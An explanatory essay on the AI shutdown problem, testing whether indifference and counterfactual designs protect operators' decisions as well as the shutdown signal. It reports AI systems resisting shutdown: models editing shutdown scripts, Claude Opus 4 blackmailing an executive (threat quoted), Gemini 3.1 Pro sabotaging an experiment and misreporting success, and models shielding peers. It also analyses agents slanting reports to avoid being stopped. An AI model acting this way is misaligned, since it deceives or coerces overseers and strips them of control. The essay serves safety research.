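# Applying indifference and counterfactual objectives to the operators' shutdown decision

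## What is the difference between protecting a shutdown signal and protecting the decision behind it?

The shutdown problem in AI safety is how to build an agent that stops when the people in charge tell it to, and that does nothing beforehand to prevent them from giving that instruction. An agent, in this literature, is a system that chooses its actions to score well on some measure its designers gave it. An agent can score higher on nearly any measure if it keeps running. For example, a system that sorts parcels can't sort any while it is off. So a capable enough agent has a reason to avoid shutdown even if nobody gave it a wish to survive. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, set out the problem in a form that much later work took up, and called an agent corrigible if it cooperates with its makers' attempts to correct it.

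Researchers have proposed several designs that remove an agent's motive to tamper with the button, sensor or reward signal through which people correct it. But the button only transmits a decision that someone made after observing and judging the agent's behavior. An agent with nothing to gain from tampering with the button may still gain from influencing that person's decision. Whether these designs can also protect the decision is a separate question.

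### From the agent's action to the off switch

An agent might run a company's servers and write a daily report on its own work. The operators, who are the people entitled to shut it down, mostly see the report, some logs and perhaps a customer's complaint, rather than the work itself. They use these observations to form beliefs about how the agent is doing, and they base the shutdown decision, whether to stop the agent or let it continue, on those beliefs. A shutdown sensor, which may be a button, a line or a typed message, then transmits their decision to the agent. If they decided to stop it, the agent either stops or fails to.

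Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, use a shorter version of this chain. Their running example is a chatbot trained to maximize the time a person spends talking to it. The chatbot could steer the conversation so that the person never asks to leave, or open a new window after the person has asked. The person is in control only if the chatbot does neither. Carey and Everitt also separate the agent's choice to obey from shutdown itself, because an agent that has built helper programs may obey an order to stop while the helpers keep running. They combine the person's decision and the request that announces it into one variable. The two are worth separating here because a fault in the message and a fault in the judgement behind it require different repairs.

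Engineers usually guard against an unreliable part by installing several, which works very well for sensors but does not protect the operators' decision to send a shutdown signal. Suppose the operators should stop the agent, and any one of three sensors can carry the order. Each sensor fails 1% of the time, independently of the others, so all three fail together once in a million times. Now suppose that 10% of the time, the agent's reports lead the operators to decide against stopping it. The sensors then work properly but have no order to carry. The chance that the agent keeps running when it should have stopped is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.000001, or about 10.00009%. With one sensor, it would be 10.9%. The second and third sensors therefore reduce the risk by about 0.9 percentage points, and a hundred more would reduce it by almost nothing.

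Reliability engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one event defeats several safeguards at once. This case is slightly unusual because nothing has broken, and every sensor would pass an inspection afterwards. Adding operators helps more than adding sensors, but only if the new operators have their own sources of information. Three operators who read the same report from the agent can all make the same mistake for the same reason.

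### Incentives and side effects

To say exactly what an agent stands to gain from misleading anyone, researchers draw a causal influence diagram. In the convention of Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, a square marks what the agent chooses, a diamond marks what it tries to maximize, and an arrow means that one thing causally affects another. (Dotted arrows, which the sketch below leaves out, mark what the agent can observe when it chooses.) With square brackets for the square and angle brackets for the diamond, the server agent looks like this:

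```
[Action] → Observations → Beliefs → Decision → Sensor → Stop → <Score>
   |                                                              ↑
   └────────────────────── work on the task ──────────────────────┘
```

The agent's action can affect its score in two ways. It affects how well the agent does its job, and better work earns more points. It also affects the operators, who decide whether to stop the agent, and a stopped agent earns no more points. An agent has an incentive to influence something, such as the operators' beliefs, if it can raise its score along a causal path that runs from its action through that thing to the score.

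Suppose the agent's work is worth 10 points if it reports honestly and keeps running, but the operators stop it half the time. Slanting the report takes effort away from the work, which is then worth 9 points, but the operators stop the agent only 10% of the time. If shutdown earns 0 points, the expected score is 5 for honesty and 8.1 for slanting, so the agent slants its report. Soares and colleagues prove more generally that if an action lowers the agent's score for running but makes a press of the button less likely, the agent will prefer that action as long as the score for shutting down is below some threshold. In this example the threshold is 7.75.

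The proof by Soares and colleagues uses only the probability that somebody presses the button, so it covers both an agent that deceives its programmers and one that bars the door to the control room, without distinguishing them. Their model reduces the belief, the decision and the sensor in the chain above to a single event, pressed or not pressed. They also warn that some actions that make a press less likely are innocent. An agent that takes extra care to ensure its helper programs can be corrected may reassure the programmers, who then rightly leave the button alone.

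An intervention, written do(X = x), sets X to x from outside, so that X no longer depends on its usual causes. On the diagram, do(Decision = continue) erases the arrow from beliefs to decision and leaves the others in place. Setting the decision this way gives no information about what the operators saw, whereas learning that they chose to continue lets us infer that they probably liked what they saw.

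Carey and Everitt define an agent as obedient if it shuts down with probability 1 when an outside intervention sets the request to "shut down". This is a good definition, but it tests only the step from the request to the shutdown. An obedient agent can still prevent the request from ever being made.

Removing the arrow from "Stop" to the score removes the agent's incentive to influence the operators. For example, if the designers score the agent only on today's work and the operators read its report tonight, the agent gains nothing by staying on. But the arrows from its action to the operators' observations and beliefs remain. If training left the agent with a habit of writing confident summaries, the operators may become too optimistic and let a faulty system run for another month. This is a side effect on beliefs, because the agent caused the change without gaining from it. The operators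 are just as wrong as if it had tricked them. Removing the incentive does stop the agent from searching for the report most likely to fool them, which is a real gain when the agent is good at searching, but it does not make the report accurate.

### What the 2015 criteria ask for

Soares and colleagues list four minimum requirements for a corrigible agent. It must tolerate, and preferably assist, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It must not attempt to manipulate or deceive them. It should tend to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least tell the programmers about the damage. And it must preserve the programmers' ability to correct or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or builds new systems.

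The ban on manipulation is a separate requirement that the other three do not imply. An agent could keep the button in good repair, obey every press at once, and build only obedient helpers, yet write its reports so that nobody ever wants to press the button. Soares and colleagues also list blocking the button and psychologically manipulating the programmers as different ways a capable agent might avoid shutdown.

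Carey and Everitt observe that the word "attempt" makes the 2015 definition partly about what the agent intends, and that the formal requirements in the same paper concern incentives. For example, the agent's utility function must not reward it for preventing the shutdown button from being pressed. Read literally, the ban therefore does not cover an agent that misleads people without trying to and without gaining by it. Carey and Everitt's own definitions concern behaviour and its consequences, which are easier to test from outside.

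Soares and colleagues considered penalizing the agent for deception and thought it a poor plan. An agent that still benefits from its programmers holding a false belief will look for some exotic way to produce that belief that the penalty's definition of deception does not cover. They would rather build a system that never searches for one. The designs that later researchers proposed mostly follow that advice and target the incentive itself.

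Much work on shutdown leaves the second criterion aside, sometimes openly. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) considers only problems near the first criterion and excludes deception. He replaces the button with a more general "shutdown request" and drops the common requirement that an agent must never cause its own shutdown, because an agent about to do something catastrophic might do well to encourage people to stop it. This exception is sensible, but it means that a blanket ban on influencing the operators would forbid some of the most desirable influence.

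### Two experiments, at two points in the chain

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave thirteen leading language models math problems to solve. A model fetched each new problem by running a short command. Partway through, it received a notice that the next use of the command would start a script that shut it down. They counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. According to Thorstad, the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

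This is interference with a channel. The experimenters had decided in advance to stop the model, and the notice announced that decision, so the only thing left to attack was the mechanism for carrying it out.

Telling the models to comply with shutdown reduced resistance to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance fell to 67% when the prompt said that shutdown should go ahead even at the expense of the task, and to 2% when the prompt ranked shutdown above every other instruction. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda (2025), of Google DeepMind, further clarified the instructions by telling three leading models how to comply, which was to keep calling the command for the next task, and resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when they told the models that the shutdown would wipe them out to make room for a more capable system.

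Thorstad seems right to conclude that the original numbers are weak evidence of shutdown resistance where both the request and its reasons are clear. The models had a task to finish and a notice that conflicted with it, and they mostly complied once told which took priority. But stating the priority works partly because a script is easy to identify, so "Let the script run" is a complete instruction. There is no equally short instruction for leaving the operators' judgement alone, because an agent has to report something, and whatever it reports will affect their beliefs.

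The channel problem has persisted in some newer models. In October 2026, Fangcun AI, a safety group in Beijing, tested DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017 with a very similar setup. The test included math problems, a warning, and a script that the model could edit, according to *Sztuczna inteligencja sabotowała mechanizm wyłączania* in the Polish daily Rzeczpospolita. *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*, in The Straits Times, reports that the model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests when given only a warning and in about 2% when told explicitly to allow shutdown. Fangcun cautioned that the model often seemed to recognize that it was being tested. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), which DeepSeek commissioned but could not revise or veto, followed a month later. That larger model rewrote the script in 40% of the relevant tests when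 the testers added no guardrails, according to Faisal's *DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script* (2026).

In the second experiment, published by Anthropic, Aengus Lynch and colleagues (2025) ran models as email agents inside a fictional company. A model could learn from the company's messages that an executive, Kyle Johnson, planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. that day and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 wrote to Johnson and threatened to tell his wife and the board about the affair. According to VentureBeat, the message ended, "Cancel the 5pm wipe, and this information remains confidential." The Decoder distinguishes this original scenario from a text-only version, in which Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail 96% of the time. Fortune (2025) reports the same rate for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, 80% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for DeepSeek-R1.

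Here the model did not tamper with any script or sensor. If Johnson had given in, he would have cancelled the wipe himself, and the working sensors would have relayed his order accurately, whether there were three or thirty.

Blackmail is a crude way for an agent to influence the shutdown decision. It threatens the operator with harm if he stops the agent, but it plants no false belief and reveals something true and alarming about the agent. A slanted report can mislead the operator without exposing the agent, and a test that counts threats will not detect it.

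Newer models do far better on the blackmail test itself. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* states that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in it. In the longer account, *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) found that training on scenarios close to the test could lower the measured rate without improving behaviour elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, had a blackmail rate near zero but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than the later Opus 4.5, which reached zero without it. The researchers add that the zero reflects their current tests and does not guarantee anything about others.

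Other tests from 2026 come closer to the slanted report. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) had models act as research agents in a fictional AI laboratory, working on a training experiment the agent had objected to. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced a key input file with one full of zeros, so that the experiment did nothing, and then posted a summary describing a routine success. It admitted the swap only when the project lead asked pointed questions before release. Gemini intervened without permission in 19 of 20 runs, 11 times covertly. Across 220 runs with eleven other models, only Kimi K2.6 intervened covertly, and it did so once.

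Lynch and colleagues tuned the scenario to find failures, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's output mentioned in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in an evaluation, so the rates are little evidence of how often this happens in ordinary use. The decision was also about a release, not a shutdown. But the mechanism carries over fairly easily, because people were about to make a decision based on a record that the agent had written.

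Models also use both routes to protect other systems from shutdown. *I'm Sorry Hal, I Can't Say That* (Toback, 2026) describes a study from Berkeley and Santa Cruz that tested seven frontier models and found that they would defy instructions in order to keep other AI agents from being deactivated. *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* (Yang) lists ways that models protect one another, including inflating scores, which affects what the operators believe, and tampering with the shutdown mechanism, which interferes with the shutdown signal.

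One case from outside the test environments is harder to classify. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) reports in *得知将被关停后，OpenAI内部模型曾考虑实现自我重启* that a model assisting a researcher inside OpenAI read in a Slack conversation that a system update would shut down its instance. It considered setting up an outside job to restart itself but dropped the idea. Instead, it saved handover notes, warned the researcher in a private message that the service would soon be interrupted, and asked for a missing access key. Once it had the key, it moved itself to the new environment.

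Marcus Williams, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said this did not yet amount to misalignment, though a model that prepares for shutdown could make other failures worse. The restart job would have bypassed the operators, while the message left the decision to them, and nothing in the account suggests it was false. A rule that protects the operators' decision has to allow such messages, or it will block information they need to decide.

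Five designs might provide this protection. Utility indifference adds compensation to the agent's score so that its expected score is the same whether or not it is shut down. Under causal indifference, the agent evaluates its plans as if something it cannot influence had determined the shutdown order. Under current-reward-function optimization, the agent judges all future outcomes by its present reward function, even if that function later changes. Decoupled approval trains an agent on people's ratings of an action sampled independently of the one it carried out. A counterfactual oracle is a question-answering system that is rewarded only when nobody reads its answer. For each design, the question is which assumption fails when the operators' decision takes the place of the button, rating or reward signal, and whether the agent's action can still affect its score through what the operators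 see and believe.

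## Can utility indifference be applied to the operators' decision?

Utility indifference compensates the agent for shutting down, so that it gains nothing by preventing or causing a shutdown. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, motivates the idea with a guard whose finger is on a detonator, ready to blow up an AI at the first hint of defection. If the AI wants to avoid being destroyed, it has to take control of the explosives, the detonator or the guard before it defects. An AI that values destruction as highly as successful defection will probably skip that step, because a simpler plan is less likely to fail. The designers can arrange this by adding a correction to what the AI values, without having to understand those values.

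### The compensating payment

Soares and colleagues work out the payment in a model with two actions. The agent takes a first action, observes whether anyone has pressed the shutdown button, and then takes a second action. The designers supply a normal utility N, which scores the agent's work, and a shutdown utility S, which is high if the agent shuts down properly. The agent's total score U is:

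```
U = N           if nobody presses the button
U = S + f(a)    if somebody presses the button

f(a) = E[N | no press; a] − E[S | press; a]
```

Here a is the first action and f(a) is the compensation term. E[N | no press; a] is the average normal utility over cases where the agent takes action a and nobody presses the button. The compensation term adds the utility the agent would have expected from carrying on and subtracts the utility it expects from shutting down.

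The payment depends only on the first action, so the agent can't change it with the second. After a press, the agent therefore just maximizes S, which means it shuts down. To see how it chooses the first action, let p be the probability of a press after action a:

```
E[U; a] = (1 − p) · E[N | no press; a] + p · (E[S | press; a] + f(a))
        = (1 − p) · E[N | no press; a] + p · E[N | no press; a]
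        = E[N | no press; a]
```

The probability p no longer affects the choice. The agent picks whichever first action has the highest expected normal utility given that nobody presses the button, as if it were certain that nobody would.

Without the compensating reward, the server agent slanted its report because slanting earned 8.1 points on average and honesty earned 5. With the reward, it gets 10 points after an honest report and 9 after a slanted one, whatever the operators do, so it reports honestly. This holds whether the agent would have lowered p by cutting a wire or by flattering a manager.

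Carey and Everitt's printed version of the algorithm has N + f where this one has S + f. That is almost certainly a misprint, because an agent with the printed score would keep maximizing N after an order to stop, and so would keep working. The result they state for the first action also follows only with S, and the 2015 paper has S there.

### From the sensor to the decision

In the 2015 model, a press is something the agent observes, so the agent's utility depends on the shutdown sensor's reading. Suppose the operators decide to stop the server agent, but a loose wire makes the sensor read "continue". The formula treats this as a case with no press, so the agent receives N for continuing to work, as if the operators had permitted it.

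The agent also wouldn't have tightened the wire beforehand if that took any time away from its work. Soares and colleagues prove that it will not give up even a little normal utility to keep its own shutdown working. Adding a penalty for the failure to S doesn't help, because if a broken shutdown lowers S by 100, the compensating term rises by 100.

Designers could replace the press in the formula with the operators' decision. Carey and Everitt partly do this by tying the compensation to the human's request. The agent then receives N if the operators decided to let it continue, and S + f if they decided to stop it. The derivation is the same, with "continue" in place of "no press".

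The agent now treats a "continue" reading as evidence about what the operators decided, so a false reading no longer counts as permission. The agent must weigh N and S by how likely each decision is. Suppose the operators decide to stop the agent half the time, and the sensor misses 1% of those orders but never invents one. After a "continue" reading, the chance that they wanted to stop it is 0.005/0.505, or about 1%. If the reward for working on is 10 with permission and −K without it, and the reward for shutting down is 0, the agent works on only if K is below 1,000. The designers can therefore make the agent more careful by raising K. If the reward were tied to the sensor instead, no value of K would have this effect.

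The score is hard to compute because the scoring system needs some way to find out what the operators decided. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) defines rewards on the agent's observable history, which is its sequence of observations and actions. If the history doesn't settle whether an event happened, the paper uses the event's probability given the history. An unseen coin toss enters the score as one half, and an unseen decision would also enter as a probability, such as a 1% chance that the operators decided to stop.

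This works if the world model that supplies the probability is correct, including in how it represents anything the agent did to the evidence. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that the agent knows and uses the true model. Real designers don't have the true model, so they would infer the operators' decision from a signed form, the minutes of a meeting or a log entry. Any such record is another shutdown sensor, because it can be wrong, missing or forged.

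A signed form in a locked cabinet indicates the operators' decision more reliably than a loose wire, so the change helps somewhat. If the designers tie the compensating utility to the form, the agent has no reason to spend effort forging it or keeping it accurate. Even a perfectly accurate form records only what the operators decided, and they may have known little when they decided.

### Managing the news

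Soares and colleagues found a worse problem. Suppose an agent gets a utility of 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. It can watch the coin, which gives an expected utility of 5, or it can build a small arm that presses the agent's shutdown button on tails. The agent builds the arm, because an unpressed button then means that the coin landed heads, which raises the expected normal utility given no press to 10.

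An agent that reports to operators can influence their decision without a physical arm. Suppose the server agent can install a safe upgrade worth 6, or a risky one worth 10 if it works and 0 if it fails, with equal odds. The risky upgrade is worth 5 on average, so the agent should choose the safe one. But the operators stop the agent when they hear of a failure. If the agent makes sure they hear of every failure, they let it continue only after successes, so the risky upgrade's value given "continue" is 10. Utility indifference compensates the agent for being stopped with that same value, so the agent scores 10 whether the risky upgrade works or fails, and it prefers that to the safe upgrade's 6.

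This happens even if the operators miss some failures. If they stop the agent after a fraction q of its failures and never after a success, the risky upgrade's value given "continue" is 10/(2 − q).

| Share of failures after which operators stop the agent | Value of the risky upgrade given "continue" | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | Safe |
| One third | 6 | Either |
| One half | 6.67 | Risky |
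| Nine tenths | 9.09 | Risky |
| All | 10 | Risky |

Better oversight therefore makes the agent more willing to gamble, which is the opposite of what anyone would want from it.

Every report in this example is true, so a rule against lying would not remove the agent's motive to choose which facts reach the operators. The agent also gains by withholding some good news. Suppose the operators catch nine failures in ten but would also stop the agent after half of its successes, perhaps because the upgrade works only with a security check switched off. The risky upgrade is then worth 8.33. If the agent doesn't mention the security check, the value returns to 9.09. Soares and colleagues also note that an agent whose programmers tended to stop it after good news would have an incentive to modify the programmers.

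They also point out that an agent with no access to its button could commit in advance to doing something destructive whenever it is disappointed, so that people stop it. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, a forum post that reprints material from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the example of an AI that terrifies its user after every setback. Several commenters object that the argument assumes an agent that maximizes expected utility, and that neither people nor language models behave much like one. This is a reasonable objection to using the argument to predict what today's models will do, but it doesn't help defend utility indifference, because the payment is also designed for such an agent.

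Other formulas may have the same problem. *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* shows that no agent can robustly satisfy both a weak form of indifference to an event such as shutdown and a condition for betting sensibly when all the available bets make that event equally likely. Soares and colleagues suggest that counterfactual reasoning might solve the news problem, and causal indifference is based on that suggestion.

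### Compensation at the moment of the order

Armstrong's original payment doesn't have this flaw when the designers apply it in full detail. He compares worlds that share the same history up to the event. By the time the operators decide, a failed upgrade is part of that history, so the payment only replaces what a failed upgrade would later earn, which is 0. The risky upgrade is worth 5 again, so the agent chooses the safe one.

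The payment in the 2015 formula averages over everything that can follow the first action, so it does not distinguish failures from successes. Soares and colleagues mention in a footnote that an agent with many steps would need a separate correction for every partial history. Armstrong proves that combining histories does no harm if the event is independent of everything before it. He recommends using something like a quantum measurement, partly so that the event's probability stays constant. If a quantum measurement ordered the shutdown, shutdown would be equally likely after a failure or a success, so the agent could not manage the news by influencing which one occurred.

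The operators' decision can't meet that assumption, and it shouldn't, because people who decided without regard to what had happened would be useless as overseers. This is the main problem when the designers tie the compensating utility to a person's judgement instead of a random event.

Too much detail in the history causes a different problem. Armstrong warns that if the AI works out that one outcome of the event has probability zero, the correction involves dividing zero by zero. A history that included everything the operators knew and how they weighed it might leave only one decision they could make. So the history has to include the failure without settling the decision.

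One reply to *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* describes a payment based on the current situation. Bob is crossing London to Tower Bridge, and he earns £1 for every minute left before midnight when he arrives. Alice has a button that changes his destination to St Paul's Cathedral. If anyone presses it, a device checks Bob's position and the traffic, then adjusts his pay so that his expected reward stays the same. If he is 20 minutes from the bridge and 30 from the cathedral, he gets an extra £10. The adjustment doesn't compensate him for time he has already lost in a traffic jam, so he has no reason to want the button pressed after bad luck.

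Bob is so indifferent that he won't spend even an extra minute on a route that passes close to both places in case Alice changes her mind. For the same reason, he has no motive to mislead or inform her, so he won't spend a minute phoning to tell her that the cathedral is closed today, although she would want to know that before pressing the button.

The example also depends on the device having as much information about the journey as Bob does. Suppose it uses an old traffic report and estimates that he is 20 minutes from the bridge when he is really 40 minutes away. A press would then pay him £20 too much, so he would want Alice to press.

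The server agent could be in the same position. Suppose the agent knows whether the risky upgrade worked but the scoring system has no record of it, so the system gives the agent the average value of 5 whenever the operators stop it. The agent then gains 5 from being stopped after a failure, when its work is worth 0, and loses 5 from being stopped after a success, when its work is worth 10. If it can arrange for the operators to stop it only after failures, the risky upgrade is worth 7.5 on average and again beats the safe one. The agent regains a motive to manage the operators' information whenever it knows something that the scoring system has no record of.

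Using the agent's own estimate would close that gap, but the agent could then raise its compensatory reward by raising the estimate. *Example of double indifference* describes an agent that gains more utility by distorting what it will later expect. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, lists as a known fault of utility indifference that the agent has an incentive to make itself expect high utility just before it shuts down. Having the operators estimate how much utility the agent would have gained would be even worse here, because the agent would have an incentive to impress them even though it was indifferent to whether they stopped it.

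### Which aims survive the move

Armstrong and O'Rourke separate three aims that people tend to run together under the name "indifference":

- Event-dependent rewards make the agent's reward depend on an event without giving the agent a motive to change the event's probability.
- Effective disbelief makes the agent act as if the event could never happen.
- Seamless transition switches the agent from one reward function to another while it stays indifferent to the switch beforehand.

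The running example is a robot at a concert venue that gives wristbands to guests who are old enough to drink and later sells drinks to anyone with a wristband. If the designers add up the rewards for the two jobs, the robot gives everyone a wristband. This earns it 0.99 per guest on average, compared with about 0.50 for giving wristbands only to guests who look old enough. An agent whose reports determine whether it may continue is in much the same position, because it helps produce the permission that it later benefits from.

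Event-dependent rewards are difficult to carry over to the operators' decision. The basic method requires an "unriggable" event, one whose probability the agent can't change by any policy. The operators' decision is riggable because it depends on what the agent does and reports. Armstrong and O'Rourke offer two ways around this, one of which rewards the agent according to what would have happened under some default policy. They note that this doesn't suit people who want to control the agent in the actual world.

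The other method, the causal counterfactual, uses events that the agent can't influence. At the concert, staff check the ID of 1% of guests at random, and the reward for serving drinks counts only those guests. A similar scheme for shutdown might send independent inspectors on 1% of days, with instructions not to read the agent's reports. But the method requires that the agent's policy can't affect the probability of the chosen events, and that those events are statistically independent of the reward attached to them. Random ID checks meet both conditions, but a competent inspector's verdict meets neither because it depends on how well the agent has behaved.

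Effective disbelief has the same weakness. Armstrong and O'Rourke show that an agent that gets a constant reward whenever some event happens will act as if the event were impossible, as long as the event is unriggable. If the agent can influence the event, it may try to bring it about to get the reward. Suppose the server agent gets 6 whenever the operators stop it, and they stop it after every failure of the risky upgrade. The risky upgrade then earns 8 on average, while the safe one still earns 6.

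Seamless transition is the easiest of these methods to apply to the operators' decision, because it doesn't require an unriggable event. Its correction uses the history at the moment of the switch, as Bob's device does. The correction equals the reward the agent could still have earned under the old reward function, minus the reward it will earn under the new one. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that the agent then acts optimally for the old reward before the switch and for the new one afterwards. Their proof covers a switch at a fixed time, so operators who might order a shutdown at any moment would need a correction ready for every history.

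The arrangement is also somewhat fragile. Since the correction leaves the agent's expected reward unchanged, the agent would lose nothing by deleting it. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest adjusting the correction slightly to make it more stable.

### When slanting a report costs nothing

All of these results concern what the agent will give up to change the decision. Cutting a cable takes effort, so an indifferent agent leaves the cable alone. But the agent has to write its report anyway, and a slanted report may take no more effort than an honest one. In that case, the compensation leaves the agent indifferent between the two, with no reason to choose the honest one.

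The agent will do the slanting if it also helps with the work. Carey and Everitt give an example in which manipulating the operator directly raises the agent's normal reward. The utility-indifferent agent manipulates the operator and then obeys whatever instruction it gets. The manipulation sometimes keeps the operator from asking for a shutdown they would have preferred. The operator's average result is −1/4, which is no better than shutting the agent down.

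Hudson's method avoids several faults of the 2015 compensation term. It lets the agent reject any update or shutdown order without penalty. It then scores each action by the value the agent would expect if it used that option, and adds a small bonus for not using it. Suppose a task is worth 10 and unplugging the off switch lowers the value by 1. Doing the task scores 10, doing it and unplugging the switch scores 9, and accepting orders adds, say, 0.1 to either score. The agent therefore scores highest by doing the task, leaving the switch alone and accepting orders.

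The method also scores the risky upgrade below the safe one, 5 against 6. It counts failures at their full weight because it doesn't restrict the calculation to cases in which the operators stay silent. Hudson also shows how to deliver the reward after the agent chooses an action but before it acts, which removes the agent's incentive to distort its beliefs.

Manipulation remains a problem when the agent loses nothing by it. Hudson notes that the method doesn't strictly discourage blocking an update in such cases, and advises developers to build an update channel that the agent can't disrupt without some loss. Engineers can do that for a cable, but it is hard to see how they could attach a loss to mentioning one true fact and leaving out another. Hudson says explicitly that the method covers only obedience to shutdown requests. Whether the agent keeps people informed depends on the goal that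 the developers start with.

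## What changes if the agent plans as if the decision were set from outside?

The compensated server agent preferred the risky upgrade because it treated "continue" as evidence that the upgrade had worked. Causal indifference removes that evidence. The agent scores each plan twice, once as if something outside the model had set the order to "continue" and once as if it had set the order to "shut down", then adds the results. With N for normal utility and S for shutdown utility as before, the score that Carey and Everitt give is:

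```
E[N | do(order = continue)] + E[S | do(order = shut down)]
```

An order from outside gives no information about the upgrade, so in the first term the risky upgrade is worth its plain average of 5 and the safe one is worth 6. If shutdown is worth 0 either way, the agent chooses the safe upgrade, however reliably the operators hear of failures.

### A die that sometimes overrules the button

Carey and Everitt credit the method to Jessica Taylor (2016), who showed how a physical device could stand in for the outside intervention. The device rolls a three-sided die that the agent can't see. With a small probability ε, the die lands on a, and a hidden mechanism stops the shutdown button from going down. With the same probability it lands on b, and the mechanism pushes the button down. The rest of the time nothing interferes, and the button responds to whoever presses it. The agent's score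 is:

```
U = q · N          if the die lands on a (button blocked)
U = (1 − q) · S    if the die lands on b (button forced down)
U = 0              otherwise
```

The designers choose q, a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight of normal work relative to proper shutdown. If ε is 0.001, then 998 runs in 1,000 do not count. In the other two, the agent cannot affect the button, so it gains nothing by pressing or guarding it. Cutting the cable would lower N from 10 to 9 in the blocked case, with no offsetting gain.

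On an ordinary day, the agent scores 0 whatever it does, but it still obeys because it can't tell an ordinary press from a forced one. When it sees the button go down, the only case that both fits what it sees and affects its score is case b, where it earns points by shutting down. Until it knows the button's state, it prepares for both cases. Taylor notes that it will gather resources early and put off important decisions until then.

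This preparation is the main advantage over the compensating payment. Suppose the server agent can build a helper program that ignores shutdown orders. The helper raises N from 10 to 11, but it keeps running after an order, which lowers S from 0 to −100. The compensated agent builds the helper because the payment makes up for the loss. If q is one half, the causally indifferent agent scores −44.5 with the helper and 5 without it, leaving out the common factor ε. It therefore doesn't build the helper. For the same reason, Carey and Everitt need only assume that some obedient policy exists for causal indifference, whereas for utility indifference they have to assume that obedience is still possible after any first action the agent might favor.

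*Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, an earlier construction that Taylor formalized from an idea of Chris Olah's, takes the weight q from the agent's own behavior. The agent can shut down at once, press its button and then shut down, make 10 paperclips (after which people shut it down), or destroy the button and make 9. If nobody presses the button, its score is the number of paperclips it made. After a press, it scores 10 for having shut down at once, 5 for pressing the button itself, and 0 for the other two actions.

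The agent treats the probability of a press, p, as fixed, although its own choices determine it. Shutting down at once scores 10p, and making 10 paperclips scores 10(1 − p). The only stable outcome is p = 1/2, where the agent chooses between these two actions by a coin toss. It never destroys the button, because that would score 4.5 and the other two actions each score 5. But half the time it shuts down when nobody has asked it to, which makes it a poor worker. A fixed q avoids this, but then the score doesn't depend on how likely a shutdown really is.

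### Bad bets and failed presses

Taylor described two problems with her design, one of which is that the agent takes bad bets. In the runs that count, the die alone determines whether the button goes down, and the agent plans as if that were always so. Suppose an operator is about to press the button, and someone offers the agent a bet that wins it 11 points if the button stays up and loses it 10 if the button goes down. The points count equally under N and S. With q at one half, the agent treats the two outcomes as equally likely and accepts. The press actually fails only once in a thousand times, so the agent loses almost 10 points on average.

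The other problem, which Taylor credits to the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, matters more for the operators' decision. If people press the button and it fails, they will try something else. Taylor imagined them using bombs, but the server agent's operators would probably cut the power. Suppose, as before, that they want to stop the agent 50% of the time after an honest report and 10% of the time after a slanted one, and that slanting the report takes some effort away from the work. If they cut the power whenever the button fails, an honest report is worth 5 in the blocked case and a slanted one is worth 8.1, the same as for an agent with no safeguard. The forced case is worth the same with either report, so the agent slants its report.

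The design thus removes every motive to touch the button but does not weaken the motive to mislead people. If the operators had no other way to stop the agent, it would earn 10 for honesty and 9 for slanting. But careful operators keep a second way to stop it, which here gives the agent its reason to deceive them. Taylor considered telling people not to resist after a failed press, but thought this brittle and unrealistic.

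She traced both problems to the agent's disregard for almost everything that might actually happen, including every case where the button does what people want. The same disregard affects how the agent behaves before a press. *stop buttons and causal graphs*, whose author came up with the idea independently, notes that such an AI will ignore a hand moving toward the button. It also won't avoid standing on a button left on the floor.

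### Moving the intervention upstream

Before operators press the button, they have to want the agent stopped, decide to stop it and try to do so. Designers can apply the intervention at any of these steps or at the button itself. How much this helps depends on the share of the agent's work, L, that worried operators can still take away once the intervention has set the order to "continue". Honesty is worth 10(1 − 0.5L) and slanting 9(1 − 0.1L), so slanting is worth more when L is above about 0.24. If designers apply the intervention at the button, operators can still cut the power, so L is 1.

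If the intervention sets whether anyone tries to stop the agent, and trying includes reaching for the power switch, nobody cuts the power in the "continue" case. The agent therefore no longer gains by calming people who would resist after a failed button press. It also has a reason to keep the button within reach, because in the "shut down" case someone is trying to stop it and it scores only if it stops.

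But someone has to define what counts as a shutdown attempt. The simulated attempts must also resemble what people do, or the agent may learn to give way only to a person who reaches for the button in one particular way. Operators who want the agent stopped, but never try to stop it in the model, may still give it less work. If they withhold 40% of its work, honesty is worth 8 and slanting is worth 8.64, so the agent still slants.

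Carey and Everitt intervene on the human's request, which in their model includes the decision behind it. In the "continue" case the operators have decided to let the agent run, so they have less reason to withhold work. If L falls to 0.1, honesty is worth 9.5 and slanting 8.91. The agent no longer has a motive to win the operators over to avoid a shutdown.

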